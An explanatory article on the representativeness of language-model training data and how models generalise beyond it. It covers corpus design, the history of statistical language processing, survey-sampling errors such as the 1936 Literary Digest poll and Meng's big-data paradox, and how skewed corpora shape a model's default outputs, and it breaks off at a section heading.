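# Representativeness of Training Data and How Language Models Generalise Beyond It

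## What language models are trained on and what "representative" means

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a text will continue by training on a very large collection of text, called its corpus. The systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learned from trillions of words, a large part of them from the web, and nobody chose those words to represent the people of any country or the speakers of any language. Yet people all over the world use these systems, including many whose languages, home regions or opinions appear little in the corpus. Research on the representativeness of training data examines how this affects them.

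Statisticians, linguists and computer scientists use "representative" in several senses, and a corpus can be representative in one sense but not in another.

### How a language model learns from a corpus

Before a model can use text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. The tokenizer usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces, so "unrepresentative" might become "un", "represent" and "ative". Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". After "For breakfast we had", the probability spreads over many foods, and which foods get the highest probabilities depends on who wrote the training text.

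Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this exercise across the whole corpus. The model's parameters start as random numbers. At each step, the training program compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens and adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities the model gives those tokens. These adjustments are meant to reduce the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. For example, −log *p* is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01.

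Because the loss is an average over tokens, every language counts according to its share of the text. If language A supplies 99.9% of the tokens and language B the other 0.1%, the total is

L = 0.999 L_A + 0.001 L_B

If the two losses start out equal, halving the loss on language B lowers the total by 0.05%, even though it would be a huge improvement for B's speakers. The formula doesn't include the number of people who speak B or who will use the model in B.

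After pretraining, a model does little except continue text. Given a question, it may well produce another question, because the web contains many lists of questions. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. People write example answers for it to imitate. People or other models judge which of two answers is better, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The model also attempts tasks whose results can be checked automatically, such as solving mathematics problems and writing computer programs. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, and that text comes from a different and much smaller set of people, so the question of whom the data represents arises again.

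### The population behind the sample

The linguist Douglas Biber wrote in a 1993 paper on corpus design, part of which appears in Lancaster University's *Corpus representativeness and balance*, that any selection of texts is a sample. This also holds for a corpus nobody designed. *What does it mean to be "representative"?* (2022), a paper on epidemiology, treats the word as meaningless until someone names the target population, which is the people or language use that a claim is about or a model is built for. To draw a sample from that population, researchers need a list of its members, called a sampling frame. The social research textbook *Bit by Bit* calls any difference between the list and the population "coverage error".

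With language, both steps are hard. Biber gives the example of speech, since no library catalogues conversations and people have new ones all the time. Sue Atkins, Jeremy Clear and Nicholas Ostler pointed out in 1992 that a corpus compiler also has to decide whether to sample the language people produce or the language they receive. A tabloid has few writers but many readers, so a corpus of what people read would give those writers a lot of weight. A corpus of what people produce would need to include a great deal of private talk and correspondence. A web crawl takes what people have put online, so it follows neither plan.

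According to a guide to corpus building from AHDS, a British data service for the humanities, an unlimited population such as a language has no "correct proportions" for a corpus to copy. That seems right for "English" or "Yoruba" in the abstract, but it is less of a problem for a population of people, whom a census can count. This is one reason anyone who calls a corpus representative should first state which population they mean.

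### Senses of "representative"

In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four articles on the phrase "representative sample", covering its use in non-scientific writing, scientific papers and the statistical literature, as well as the history of the idea. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) lists five meanings of the phrase from the first article, and the online course book *Statistics and language* finds nine in the whole series. Two later papers apply these meanings to machine learning. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the word's history and politics, and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) looks for measurable versions.

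Sometimes "representative" is used only as praise. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found this use in 10 of 108 papers that presented new datasets at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. One paper described its dataset, which was taken from Wikipedia, as representative of all possible information of its type, but gave no reason.

"Representative" can also mean that no selective force pushed some members of the population into the sample or kept others out. Random selection is the usual way to achieve this, but the resulting sample may still differ from the population. *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020) gives the example of the National Comorbidity Survey, an American psychiatric survey whose selection was about as close to random as a survey of its size can get. Its core sample was 47.5% male, while the country was 49.1% male, so the researchers gave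 men's answers extra weight. Web text isn't representative in this sense, even before filtering, because people choose whether to publish online.

Most people who ask for representative data probably want a sample with the same proportions as the population. Anders Kiær, the Norwegian statistician who proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, called this an "approximate miniature". Chasalow and Levy read Kiær as hoping the sample would match the population on every variable at once, so that it could answer any later question. They call this impossible. Each added variable multiplies the number of groups to match. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard built a miniature from census records using sex, three age bands and nine categories of race, which makes 54 groups. Adding fifty regions would make 2,700, many of them nearly empty. A sample can therefore be proportionate only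 on a limited set of chosen features. For example, a corpus can represent each language in exact proportion to its speakers and still contain hardly anything by people over seventy.

A typical case represents a group by being close to its average or its ideal, and someone has to decide what the ideal is. Chasalow and Levy describe the example of *Middletown*, Robert and Helen Lynd's 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life, but they also wanted one with few Black and foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They left Muncie's Black residents out of their results, and newspapers received the book as a portrait of the nation. Something similar can happen with a language model's default, which is what it writes when the prompt does not specify a group or place.

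Coverage requires the sample to include every relevant kind of member, in any proportions. Biber defined representativeness this way in 1993, as the extent to which a sample includes "the full range of variability" in its population. For a corpus, this meant the range of text types, such as press reports, academic prose and mystery fiction, and the range of linguistic features, which occur at different rates in different types. If a corpus lacks a text type, estimates from it will be wrong for the features associated with that type. Following the textbooks on sampling, Biber put the definition of the target population and the method of sampling before sample size, which was where most researchers started.

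In machine learning, "representative" most often means coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found this sense in 61% of the NeurIPS dataset papers, against 14% for the miniature. They also tested how the choice between the two affects a model's predictions. Using American census records, they fitted simple regression models that predict income from facts such as age, education and hours worked. One model learned from a miniature of California, about 31,000 people. Another learned from a coverage sample of the same size, which favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics. On other Californians, the miniature gave the smaller error, 0.79 against 0.83 (the mean squared error for the logarithm of income). In the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage sample did better in 41 of the 50 places, and by 4% on average. Within California, it also reduced the measured disparities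 between white and Native American residents.

These were linear models of income, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about language models. The mechanism is more likely to apply to them. Training on a miniature keeps the average error low, and that average mostly reflects the majority. Training for coverage gives up some of that accuracy to learn about cases that are rare in the sampled population but may be common elsewhere. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that their method helps a marginalised group only if its members look unusual in the recorded data.

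Finally, a sample can be good enough for a purpose, whatever its composition. A few dozen recordings from one town can refute the claim that a dialect lacks a certain construction, though they cannot show how many speakers use it. Corpus linguists have tended towards this view too. Under Geoffrey Leech's 1991 definition, as reported in Lancaster University's *Representativeness, balance and sampling*, a corpus is representative if findings from it generalise to the language variety in question. *Corpus Design and Representativeness in Practice* (Egbert, Biber and colleagues, 2022) ties representativeness to a specific research goal. This is a change for Biber, whose 1993 definition did not mention a goal.

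Because "representative" has so many senses, Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word is rarely clear on its own. Survey research, where the idea began, still has no standard measure of representativeness, according to *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026).

### A language with 0.1% of the speakers

A corpus can match a population's mix of languages exactly and still contain far too little of one language for a model to learn it. Suppose a country has 100 million people and ten languages, the smallest of which has 100,000 speakers, or 0.1% of the population. In a corpus of one billion tokens divided in proportion to speakers, that language gets one million tokens, roughly the length of eight novels. Many of its ordinary words will appear once or not at all, and mistakes in that language will barely affect the loss.

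If each language instead gets 100 million tokens, the small language has a hundred times as much text as before, and the corpus covers all ten languages properly. But the corpus badly misrepresents the country, because one token in ten comes from a language that one person in a thousand speaks. Estimates of what the country talks about would be wrong if they were based on this corpus. The big languages also lose text. One with 60% of the speakers drops from 600 million tokens to 100 million.

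If a proportionate corpus grows to one trillion tokens, the small language gets a billion, ten times what it had under equal shares, though its share is still 0.1%. Whether a model can learn the language depends much more on this amount than on the share, which determines only whether the corpus is proportionate. But a billion tokens from 100,000 speakers is an average of 10,000 tokens of digital text per speaker, including children, and many small languages have nothing close to that.

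Chasalow and Levy found the same split in research on fairness. Some researchers use "representation bias" to mean that a sample's proportions are wrong, while others use it to mean that small groups get worse results even when the proportions are right. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini call a dataset "user-representative" when it represents each subgroup of users equally, which may require oversampling the small ones. So two people who both ask for representative data for the invented country can want different corpora.

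### Whether the data match and whether the model works

Whether the data matches a stated population and whether the model works for that population are separate questions. Researchers can answer the first by counting, once someone has named the population and the features that matter. To answer the second, they need to test the model on that population's language and tasks.

A model can fail even when its training data matches the population it serves. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hate-speech detector for use wherever people speak Portuguese. Brazil has by far the most people of any Portuguese-speaking country, so a corpus in proportion to speakers would be mostly Brazilian. The word *bicha* is a slur in Brazil but means a queue in Portugal. A detector trained on this corpus could accurately reflect the world's Portuguese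 speakers and still flag someone in Lisbon for complaining about a queue at the post office. The paper points out that the amount of text needed from a community does not necessarily depend on its size; it matters more whether the community uses the language differently in ways that affect the task. The paper is about data for testing models, but the same reasoning applies to training data.

A model can also work in settings that its training data do not match. In another of their examples, developers want a system to read street signs in the United States, Indonesia, Japan and the United Kingdom, but have only American images. According to Bergman and colleagues, Indonesian and Japanese signs follow the American standard, so a model trained on the American images might do well in both countries without having seen any of their signs. They see no reason to expect it to work in the United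 Kingdom, where signs follow a different standard. Without Japanese signs to test on, developers cannot be sure that the model will work even in Japan.

The usual test in machine learning does not close this gap. Developers hold back part of their data, test the model on it, and report how well the model "generalises". As Chasalow and Levy point out, the held-back part comes from the same collection as the rest. A high score means that the model learned the collection's patterns and did not merely memorise its examples, but it does not show that those patterns hold for people outside the collection. Developers cannot learn how a model handles British signs by testing it on American photographs, however many they hold back.

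## From hand-written rules and designed corpora to models learned from found text

Researchers began judging language models by their scores on held-back data only fairly recently. For most of the twentieth century, they wrote rules to make computers handle language and compiled corpora to a plan when they wanted evidence about a language. From the 1970s onwards, the dominant approach became models learned from found text, which is text written for some other purpose that researchers happened to be able to get. These models worked far better than the old rules, but gave much less reason to expect a result to hold for another group of speakers.

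### Rules and planned corpora

A grammar rule covers sentences that nobody has produced yet. The rule that English articles come before their nouns, for example, applies to every article and noun in the language, and any speaker who does otherwise is a counterexample. Linguists often checked rules against their own intuitions, so a rule might hold only for their own variety of English. Church and Mercer (1993), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora*, mention that "writer" and "rider" sound nearly identical in many American dialects. A speech recogniser with that rule would fit other dialects badly, but anyone could read the rule and see which speakers it left out.

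The compilers of a designed corpus set its limits by choosing what to sample. Henry Kučera and W. Nelson Francis built the Brown Corpus at Brown University in the 1960s from 500 extracts of American English published in 1961, about a million words in all, covering fifteen kinds of writing. The British National Corpus has 100 million words and covers spoken and written British English of the late twentieth century. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts picked each of its texts by hand and arranged the copyright permissions. Someone who counts passive verbs in the Brown Corpus can generalise the result to American print of 1961, but the corpus's design gives no grounds for extending it to conversation or to Australian newspapers.

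### The turn in speech recognition

Statistical methods first beat rules in speech recognition, as Church and Mercer recount. Mercer worked in the IBM group that did much of this work. In 1972, IBM's recogniser used hand-written rules to turn sound into phoneme labels, then looked for a matching sentence in an artificial grammar small enough to fit on one sheet of paper, using bonuses and penalties that its builders had set by hand. It got 35% of the test sentences right.

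The group replaced the bonuses and penalties with probabilities. Given a sound signal A, the new system looked for the word sequence W with the highest value of

P(W) × P(A | W)

The first factor is the probability that someone would say those words, and the second is the probability of that sound if they do. The first comes from a language model. IBM used a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, using counts from a large sample of text. With such a model, a machine can choose "a writer of novels" over "a rider of novels" when the two sound alike. The probabilities it assigns depend on the sample, and one of IBM's samples was 90 million words of its own office correspondence.

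At first, two members of the group spent several weeks setting the probabilities by hand. With those values, the search was so slow that it finished only 10 of 100 test sentences and got 2 right. After training on 200 recorded sentences, the system got 77 right, and after 1,070 it got 83. The group then began removing the expert knowledge. Without the rules about how pronunciation varies, the trained system still got 75 right. Without even a pronouncing dictionary, so that it treated "through" as "tuh huh ruh oh uu guh huh", it got 43, more than the original system with all its rules. The rules helped, but training helped much more. By 1977, a later version that had also learned how to cut the signal into sounds got 95% of sentences right, compared with 73% when that step used hand-tuned rules.

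### "More data are better data"

Research on written language followed the same path. In *A Linguistically Interpreted Corpus of German Newspaper Text* (1998), Skut, Brants and colleagues described a shift from "purely introspective" research to a data-driven view of language. They took their own text from a single newspaper, the *Frankfurter Rundschau*, which they could get on CD-ROM.

One early success was part-of-speech tagging, in which a program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Church and Mercer use the example "I see a bird". Dictionaries list "see" as a noun too (as in the Holy See), and a parser cannot rule out reading the sentence as four nouns on grammatical grounds, because English allows strings such as "city school committee meeting". Counting solves the problem, because "see" is a verb in 771 of its 772 occurrences in the Brown Corpus. Programs that used such counts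 labelled at least 95% of words correctly.

Researchers disagreed about whether the corpus used for counting had to be balanced. At a lexicography conference in 1991, Randolph Quirk defended balance, while John Sinclair argued that it might be impossible to achieve and that every corpus has its quirks. The audience voted that a corpus does not need to be balanced. Church and Mercer leaned the same way, citing the word "imaginable". James Murray, the editor of the *Oxford English Dictionary*, had complained in the 1870s that volunteers' slips contained no example of it, because readers collected rare words and passed over ordinary ones. The Brown Corpus has no examples either, but a 7-million-word collection from the *Wall Street Journal* has 41, and 46 million words of Associated Press news from 1988 have 36. Church and Mercer concluded that "more data are better data", at least for finding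 examples.

The same figures show how inaccurate found text can be as a measure of word frequency. The *Wall Street Journal* used "imaginable" about thirty times as often per million words as a collection of abstracts from the US Department of Energy. Church and Mercer knew about this problem and proposed requiring only that the quirks of different corpora be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than balance. "Hear! Hear!" is common in Canadian parliamentary debates but probably not in energy abstracts, so comparing the two exposes the quirk. The method fails when all the corpora share a quirk. If people who rarely write for publication are missing from every source, comparing the sources will not reveal their absence.

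Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, ran the experiment that people most often cite for the value of more training data. The task was to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so they could train on a billion words without labelling any by hand, a thousand times more than anyone had used on this problem. They compared four learning methods, and all four were still improving at a billion words. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers might do better to spend money on larger corpora than on cleverer algorithms. They tested on the *Wall Street Journal* and kept that newspaper out of the training data, which made the test stricter than usual, but the training and test texts were both edited English prose.

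In a less famous part of the paper, Banko and Brill found that adding data could also lower accuracy. They had the program label new text itself, keeping only the cases on which ten versions of it agreed. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% as the program added up to 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% at 500 million. They thought the likely reason was that bias in how the program selected the extra examples had come to outweigh the benefit of having more of them.

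### Prediction in place of theory

In the same year, Breiman (2001) made the general case in *Statistical Modeling*, which divided statisticians into two cultures. In one, to which Breiman assigned 98% of statisticians, researchers assume that a particular random process generated the data, fit its parameters and draw conclusions from them. If the assumed process is a poor match for the real one, those conclusions may be wrong, and Breiman argued that the standard checks often miss the mismatch. In the other culture, researchers treat the process as unknown, look for any algorithm that predicts well, and judge it by its accuracy on a test set.

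Breiman's evidence came partly from consulting work. One project aimed to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra. Breiman's team divided 30,000 known compounds at random into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing, and a decision tree reached 95% accuracy. The tree chose among 1,500 yes-or-no questions that the team had based on knowledge of chemistry, so the method still relied partly on theory. Breiman also compared single decision trees with "forests" of many trees that vote. On a letter-recognition task, the forest reduced the error from 12.4% to 3.4%, although it is hard to follow how a forest reaches its answer.

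Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, went much further than Breiman, who had left room for assumed models wherever they suited the problem. In his 2008 essay "The End of Theory", Anderson argued that with enough data, correlation is sufficient and scientists can stop looking for models. His evidence was a handful of success stories, such as Google ranking web pages by their links without any account of why one page is better than another.

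For language, the best-known statement came from three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They noted that an informal, incomplete grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages, and doubted that the study of language would ever have theories as neat as those of physics. They argued that speech recognition and machine translation had advanced because people already produce huge numbers of transcripts and translations for their own purposes. By then Google had a corpus of a trillion words from public web pages, which it had announced in 2006 in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, remarking that "there's no data like more data". Norvig's *Natural Language Corpus Data* says the corpus contained spelling mistakes and LOL cats as well as the collected works of Dickens and Austen. Halevy and colleagues accepted that such text was messier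 than the Brown Corpus, but thought it mattered more that it was a million times larger. In *Semantic interpretation and the effectiveness of big data*, the blogger glinden (2009) highlighted a bolder claim from their article, that people care about only a limited number of distinctions, so for many tasks a billion or so examples are practically a closed set that represents what a system needs.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published an essay in 2019 called "The Bitter Lesson", which was mainly about computing power. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, and that general methods that could use more computation had overtaken those systems. Later language models support his argument, since developers have made large gains by training larger models on more text.

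### What a held-out score can establish

A theory comes with conditions under which it applies, and a sampling design comes with a population it is meant to represent. Neither is infallible. Jost (2018), in *Object oriented models vs. data analysis*, points out that Newton's equations predict the orbits of planets very well but are useless in practice for large numbers of gravitating bodies, and that physicists cannot fully explain why simple laws work at some scales and not at others. But a stated condition lets people check whether a new case meets it. A model learned from found text comes with no such statement, and is justified instead by its score on data it was not trained on.

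According to Breiman, this method makes one assumption, that all the data come independently from a single unknown distribution. However large the test set, a held-out score estimates the error only on that distribution, and what users type may be distributed differently. Suppose 99% of a collection is in one variety of a language, where a model makes mistakes 5% of the time, and 1% is in another, where it makes mistakes 40% of the time. The held-out error is 5.35%, but if half the users write in the second variety, the error across all users is 22.5%. Developers could discover this by scoring the varieties separately, but only if the collection contains both.

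Church and Mercer counted 140 occurrences of the name "Kennedy" in the Brown Corpus. The counts in successive tenths of the corpus are 58, 57, 2, 12, 6, 1, 4, 0, 0 and 0, probably because the corpus opens with newspapers and ends with fiction. Someone who had only the first two tenths, and held back a random part of them as a test, would find the name at a steady rate of about 575 per million words. At that rate the last three tenths should contain about 170 occurrences, but they contain none.

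The same words can also mean different things in different sources. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes a hypothetical system that learns from film reviews to tell praise from complaint. In a film review, "runs for a long time" may be a complaint, but in a review of an electric toothbrush it is praise.

In a published reply to Breiman, the statistician David Cox accepted that a black box may be the best choice when the new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in short-term economic forecasting. But people often need predictions for quite different conditions, such as how many cancers the United States would avoid if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Cox thought these predictions became more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

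One remedy is to test on data from a different source, as Banko and Brill did. Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, reports a proposal to make this standard practice, and adds that it requires knowing what the training data contains. This is hard to know for web corpora. OpenAI tried to remove documents that overlapped with its tests from the training data of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and only partly succeeded. Piktus and colleagues built a search engine for the training corpus of BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022. Searches with it have already shown that one standard test is unsuitable for BLOOM because the corpus contains material from the test.

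### Is the corpus the whole "data universe"?

An anonymous reviewer of Rogers's paper argued that training sets had become so large that they were "not a sample at all, they are the entire data universe". Rogers replies that this would be true only if the corpus held everything people say and write. Nobody has collected all speech, and Rogers hopes nobody will, for ethical, legal and practical reasons. Training sets are therefore still samples, and they miss some language because some people have little access to technology, some are better able than others to protect their privacy and copyright, and platforms such as Facebook keep much of their users' writing out of reach.

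The best-known version of this argument is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), where Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argue that size does not guarantee diversity. They describe a series of steps that each favour people who are already well represented: who gets online and writes, who stays on a site despite harassment, which sites developers collect, and which pages they filter out. Making the corpus larger repeats these steps, so it does not undo their effects. Their example is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Of Reddit's American users, 67% were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. These figures describe the people who chose the pages, most of which they did not write, but the choice still favours what interests young men. Jack Grieve and colleagues have since argued from sociolinguistics that the variety of a corpus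 matters more than its size. Statisticians can also calculate how far a large but skewed sample will mislead.

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, responded to Bender and colleagues that some uses call for a model of language as people actually use it. Rogers agrees, but asks which people. GPT-2's corpus is a good sample for studying the outlook of Reddit users, but a poor one for studying everybody's. Rogers answers Sutton's lesson by saying that chess and Go are closed worlds with known rules. This was a poor forecast, since the same approach has gone on to succeed far beyond games, but the difference is real. A program can learn Go by playing against itself, because the rules determine who won and no group of people can be missing from the data, but it cannot learn how people in a particular town speak by practising alone.

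Models learned from data outperformed every rule-based system, and designed corpora were far too small for training them. The British National Corpus needed only 100 million words, so its compilers could choose every text, but Google's 2006 corpus was already ten thousand times that size. Rogers argues that taking whatever text is easiest to get is also a choice, so developers should decide deliberately what goes into a corpus and document whose language it contains, even though they need not choose every text by hand.

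## When a large but skewed sample misleads, and when it does not

The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936 is the standard example of a large sample that misled. The *Digest*, an American weekly magazine, posted ballots to ten million people before that year's presidential election and got almost 2.4 million back. It predicted that the Republican Alf Landon would beat President Franklin Roosevelt with 54% of the vote. Roosevelt won with 61%, and Landon carried only Maine and Vermont.

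In their final report, *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936), the editors wrote that the figures were "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". They trusted the method because it had picked the winner of every presidential election since 1916. But the poll had also overstated the Republican share in every state in 1928, as Chance, Kerr and Palmer point out in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*. Few people minded because the Republican, Herbert Hoover, won so easily.

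Counting only the two main candidates, the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll was wrong by 19.6 points. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, attributes 13.7 of these points to who replied and 5.9 to the mailing list. Who replied mattered because nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, but only about a fifth of Roosevelt's did. The list came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, so it favoured the well-off, but Lusinchi reweighted a Gallup poll from May 1937 and found that 53.9% of people with a car or a telephone had voted for Roosevelt. Textbooks usually attribute the error to the list, while *Bit by Bit* attributes it to both the list and the low response.

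That split is rough because it relies on 764 people who remembered receiving a ballot, and 64% of them said they had returned it, when the true rate was 24%. Peverill Squire, working from the same Gallup poll in 1988, attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to the response. Web text has both problems, because some people are not online and many of those who are online publish very little.

### What 2.3 million answers are worth

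Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how the error of a sample depends on its size and on who gets into it. Take a population of N people and give each a value, such as 1 for voting for a certain candidate and 0 for not doing so. A sample of n people is a fraction f = n/N of the population. Then

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the values across the population, which measures how much people differ. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the population between a person's value and whether the sample includes that person. If the candidate's supporters are slightly less likely than other people to answer, ρ is slightly below zero.

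The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded values are correct. The error of the sample mean equals the covariance between inclusion and value, divided by f. Inclusion is either 1 or 0, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and the covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ. Dividing this covariance by f gives the formula.

Meng applied it to the American election of 2016. By a rough guess, all the polls of the final weeks together reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. A large election survey suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. In a close race σ is about 0.5, so the size of the error is

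0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 0.5/√400, which is also 0.025. The 2.3 million answers are therefore worth about as much as 400 random ones.

In a tied race, a ρ of −0.005 means that 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everybody else, a difference hardly anyone would notice. A researcher who mistook the responses for a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.07 points, far smaller than the real error. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

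In general, the equivalent random sample has a size of about

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

The number of answers matters only as a fraction of the population. Doubling the number of people polled to 2% of voters would raise the size of the equivalent random sample from about 400 to about 800, while halving ρ would raise it to 1,600. The *Digest* heard from about 5% of voters, and its error implies a ρ of about 0.09. By this formula, its two million ballots were as informative as a random sample of six people.

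Size helps when a dataset covers most of a population. Meng compares administrative records covering 80% of a population with a random survey that samples 1% of it and gets a 60% response rate. The records give the better estimate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. No corpus contains close to 80% of what people say and write.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample has no data on the people left out. Meng could estimate it only because the election revealed the true result. For most questions about language or opinion, researchers would need a census or a small, careful survey to compare with the corpus.

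The identity applies whenever someone uses a corpus to estimate an average, such as the share of English speakers who hold an opinion. It also applies to test scores, because a model's accuracy is an average over every input it could meet, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, make this point about image recognition, where testers can seldom draw a random sample of everything a camera might see. If a test collection slightly favours inputs the model handles well, the score will be too high, and adding more images from the same source will not correct it. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that held-out tests have little statistical foundation.

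### Levels, changes and rankings

A dispute over a pandemic survey suggests that this conclusion is too strong for some uses of a test. From 2020, Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook ran a survey that collected about 250,000 American responses a week, but it overestimated how many people had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Using Meng's identity, Valerie Bradley and colleagues calculated in 2021 that a week's responses estimated vaccination only as accurately as a random sample of 20 people would have.

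Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied in defence of the survey in *Big data, big problems*. They accepted that it overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to detect changes and compare places. The identity applies only to estimating a population value. They tested a different goal, ranking the 50 states by vaccination rate, which a random sample of 20 people could not do at all. On 27 March 2021, close to the survey's worst date, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as the survey did. By summer it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000.

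They also showed that ρ can rise even if the way people enter the sample stays the same. Suppose one half of the population is twice as likely as the other to get vaccinated and four times as likely to answer a survey. If 20% of that first half is vaccinated, the survey overestimates the national rate by 3 percentage points, and if 80% is, by 12. The error grows because the gap in vaccination rates between the halves has widened, although each half still answers at the same rate. ρ therefore depends on the question as well as the sample, so a corpus has a different ρ for each question asked of it, and no single number measures its quality.

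Reinhart and Tibshirani's other objection concerns measurement error. In one of their examples, half the population is vaccinated and an interviewer visits a random sample, but is so intimidating that everyone claims to have had the vaccine. Putting the resulting error into Meng's formula would give a large "data defect correlation", even though the sample was random. Meng had stated that the recorded values must be trustworthy. Text often fails this condition because people online joke, exaggerate and write what their audience wants to read.

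Reinhart and Tibshirani were defending their own survey, but a separate team reached similar results. In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) compared the survey with official records in the United States and India. A typical week of American responses estimated the vaccination rate only as accurately as a random sample of 15 people would, but it estimated the change since the previous week as accurately as a random sample of about 10,000. In India the figures were 2 and about 1,900. Subtracting one week's estimate from the next removes most of an error that stays roughly constant.

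By the same reasoning, a skewed test can overstate the accuracy of two models and still rank them correctly if the skew favours them equally. It may not favour them equally, because a model trained on more text from the test's source has an advantage on that test.

### Why a language model is more than an average

A language model estimates a separate set of probabilities for every context, so a skew in the corpus does not affect all its predictions alike. To see which ones it affects, suppose that each text comes from a writer in some group *g*, such as a country or an age band. Theorists often set up the problem in a similar way. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), for example, each document has a hidden context that influences all its words. If *x* is the text so far and *y* the next token, the corpus as a whole follows

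p(y|x) = Σ p(g|x) · p_g(y|x)

where the sum runs over the groups. The term p_g(y|x) is how often writers in group *g* continue *x* with *y*, and p(g|x) is the probability that a text beginning with *x* came from group *g*.

Training pushes the model towards this mixture. If the model assigns the probabilities q(y|x), its average loss in context *x* is

−Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x)

with the sum over possible next tokens. This is smallest when q equals p. Suppose that a word has two spellings and 75% of the corpus uses the first. A model that gives the first spelling a probability of 0.75 has an average loss of 0.56. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69. At 0.9 it is 0.65, and at 0.99 it is 1.16, because the model pays heavily each time the second spelling turns up. A model does best by reproducing the proportions it was trained on.

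This result requires enough training data, a sufficiently flexible model and effective optimisation (*I Predict Therefore I Am*, 2025). Large pretrained models probably come close to meeting these requirements in common contexts but fall well short in rare ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. Post-training then changes the probabilities, so the mixture describes a pretrained model better than it describes a chatbot.

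How much a group's share of the corpus matters depends on p(g|x), the probability that a writer from group *g* produced the text *x*. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the group's share multiplied by how often its writers produce *x*. Suppose a corpus is 75% American and 25% British, and that Americans always write "color" and Britons always write "colour". After "The sky was a strange", which both groups are equally likely to write, the model gives "color" a probability of 75%. If the text instead begins "The lorry was a strange", and Britons use such openings fifty times as often, the odds that the writer is American fall from 3:1 to 3:50, and the probability of "color" falls to about 6%.

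If the context fully identifies the group, p(g|x) is 1 for that group and the mixture reduces to p_g(y|x), which does not depend on the groups' proportions in the corpus. The smaller group is then at a disadvantage only because the model has seen fewer examples of its writing.

That loss can still be serious. Kalai and colleagues show that for facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. Many facts about a thinly covered town will appear once or never, and naming the town in the prompt won't help.

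A context often contains little information about who is writing, and a one-line question may contain almost none. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that a context carries only partial information about the hidden concepts that determine the next token. When the context contains little information about the writer's group, the probability of each group given the context, p(g|x), stays close to that group's share of the corpus, and the model defaults to the majority's form.

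When the group is hidden, Meng's warning does apply to the model, because the 75% is an average over everybody who wrote such a text. If half the model's users are British, the default is 25 points away from their actual mix, and collecting more text from the same sources will not reduce that gap.

### How decoding can enlarge a skew

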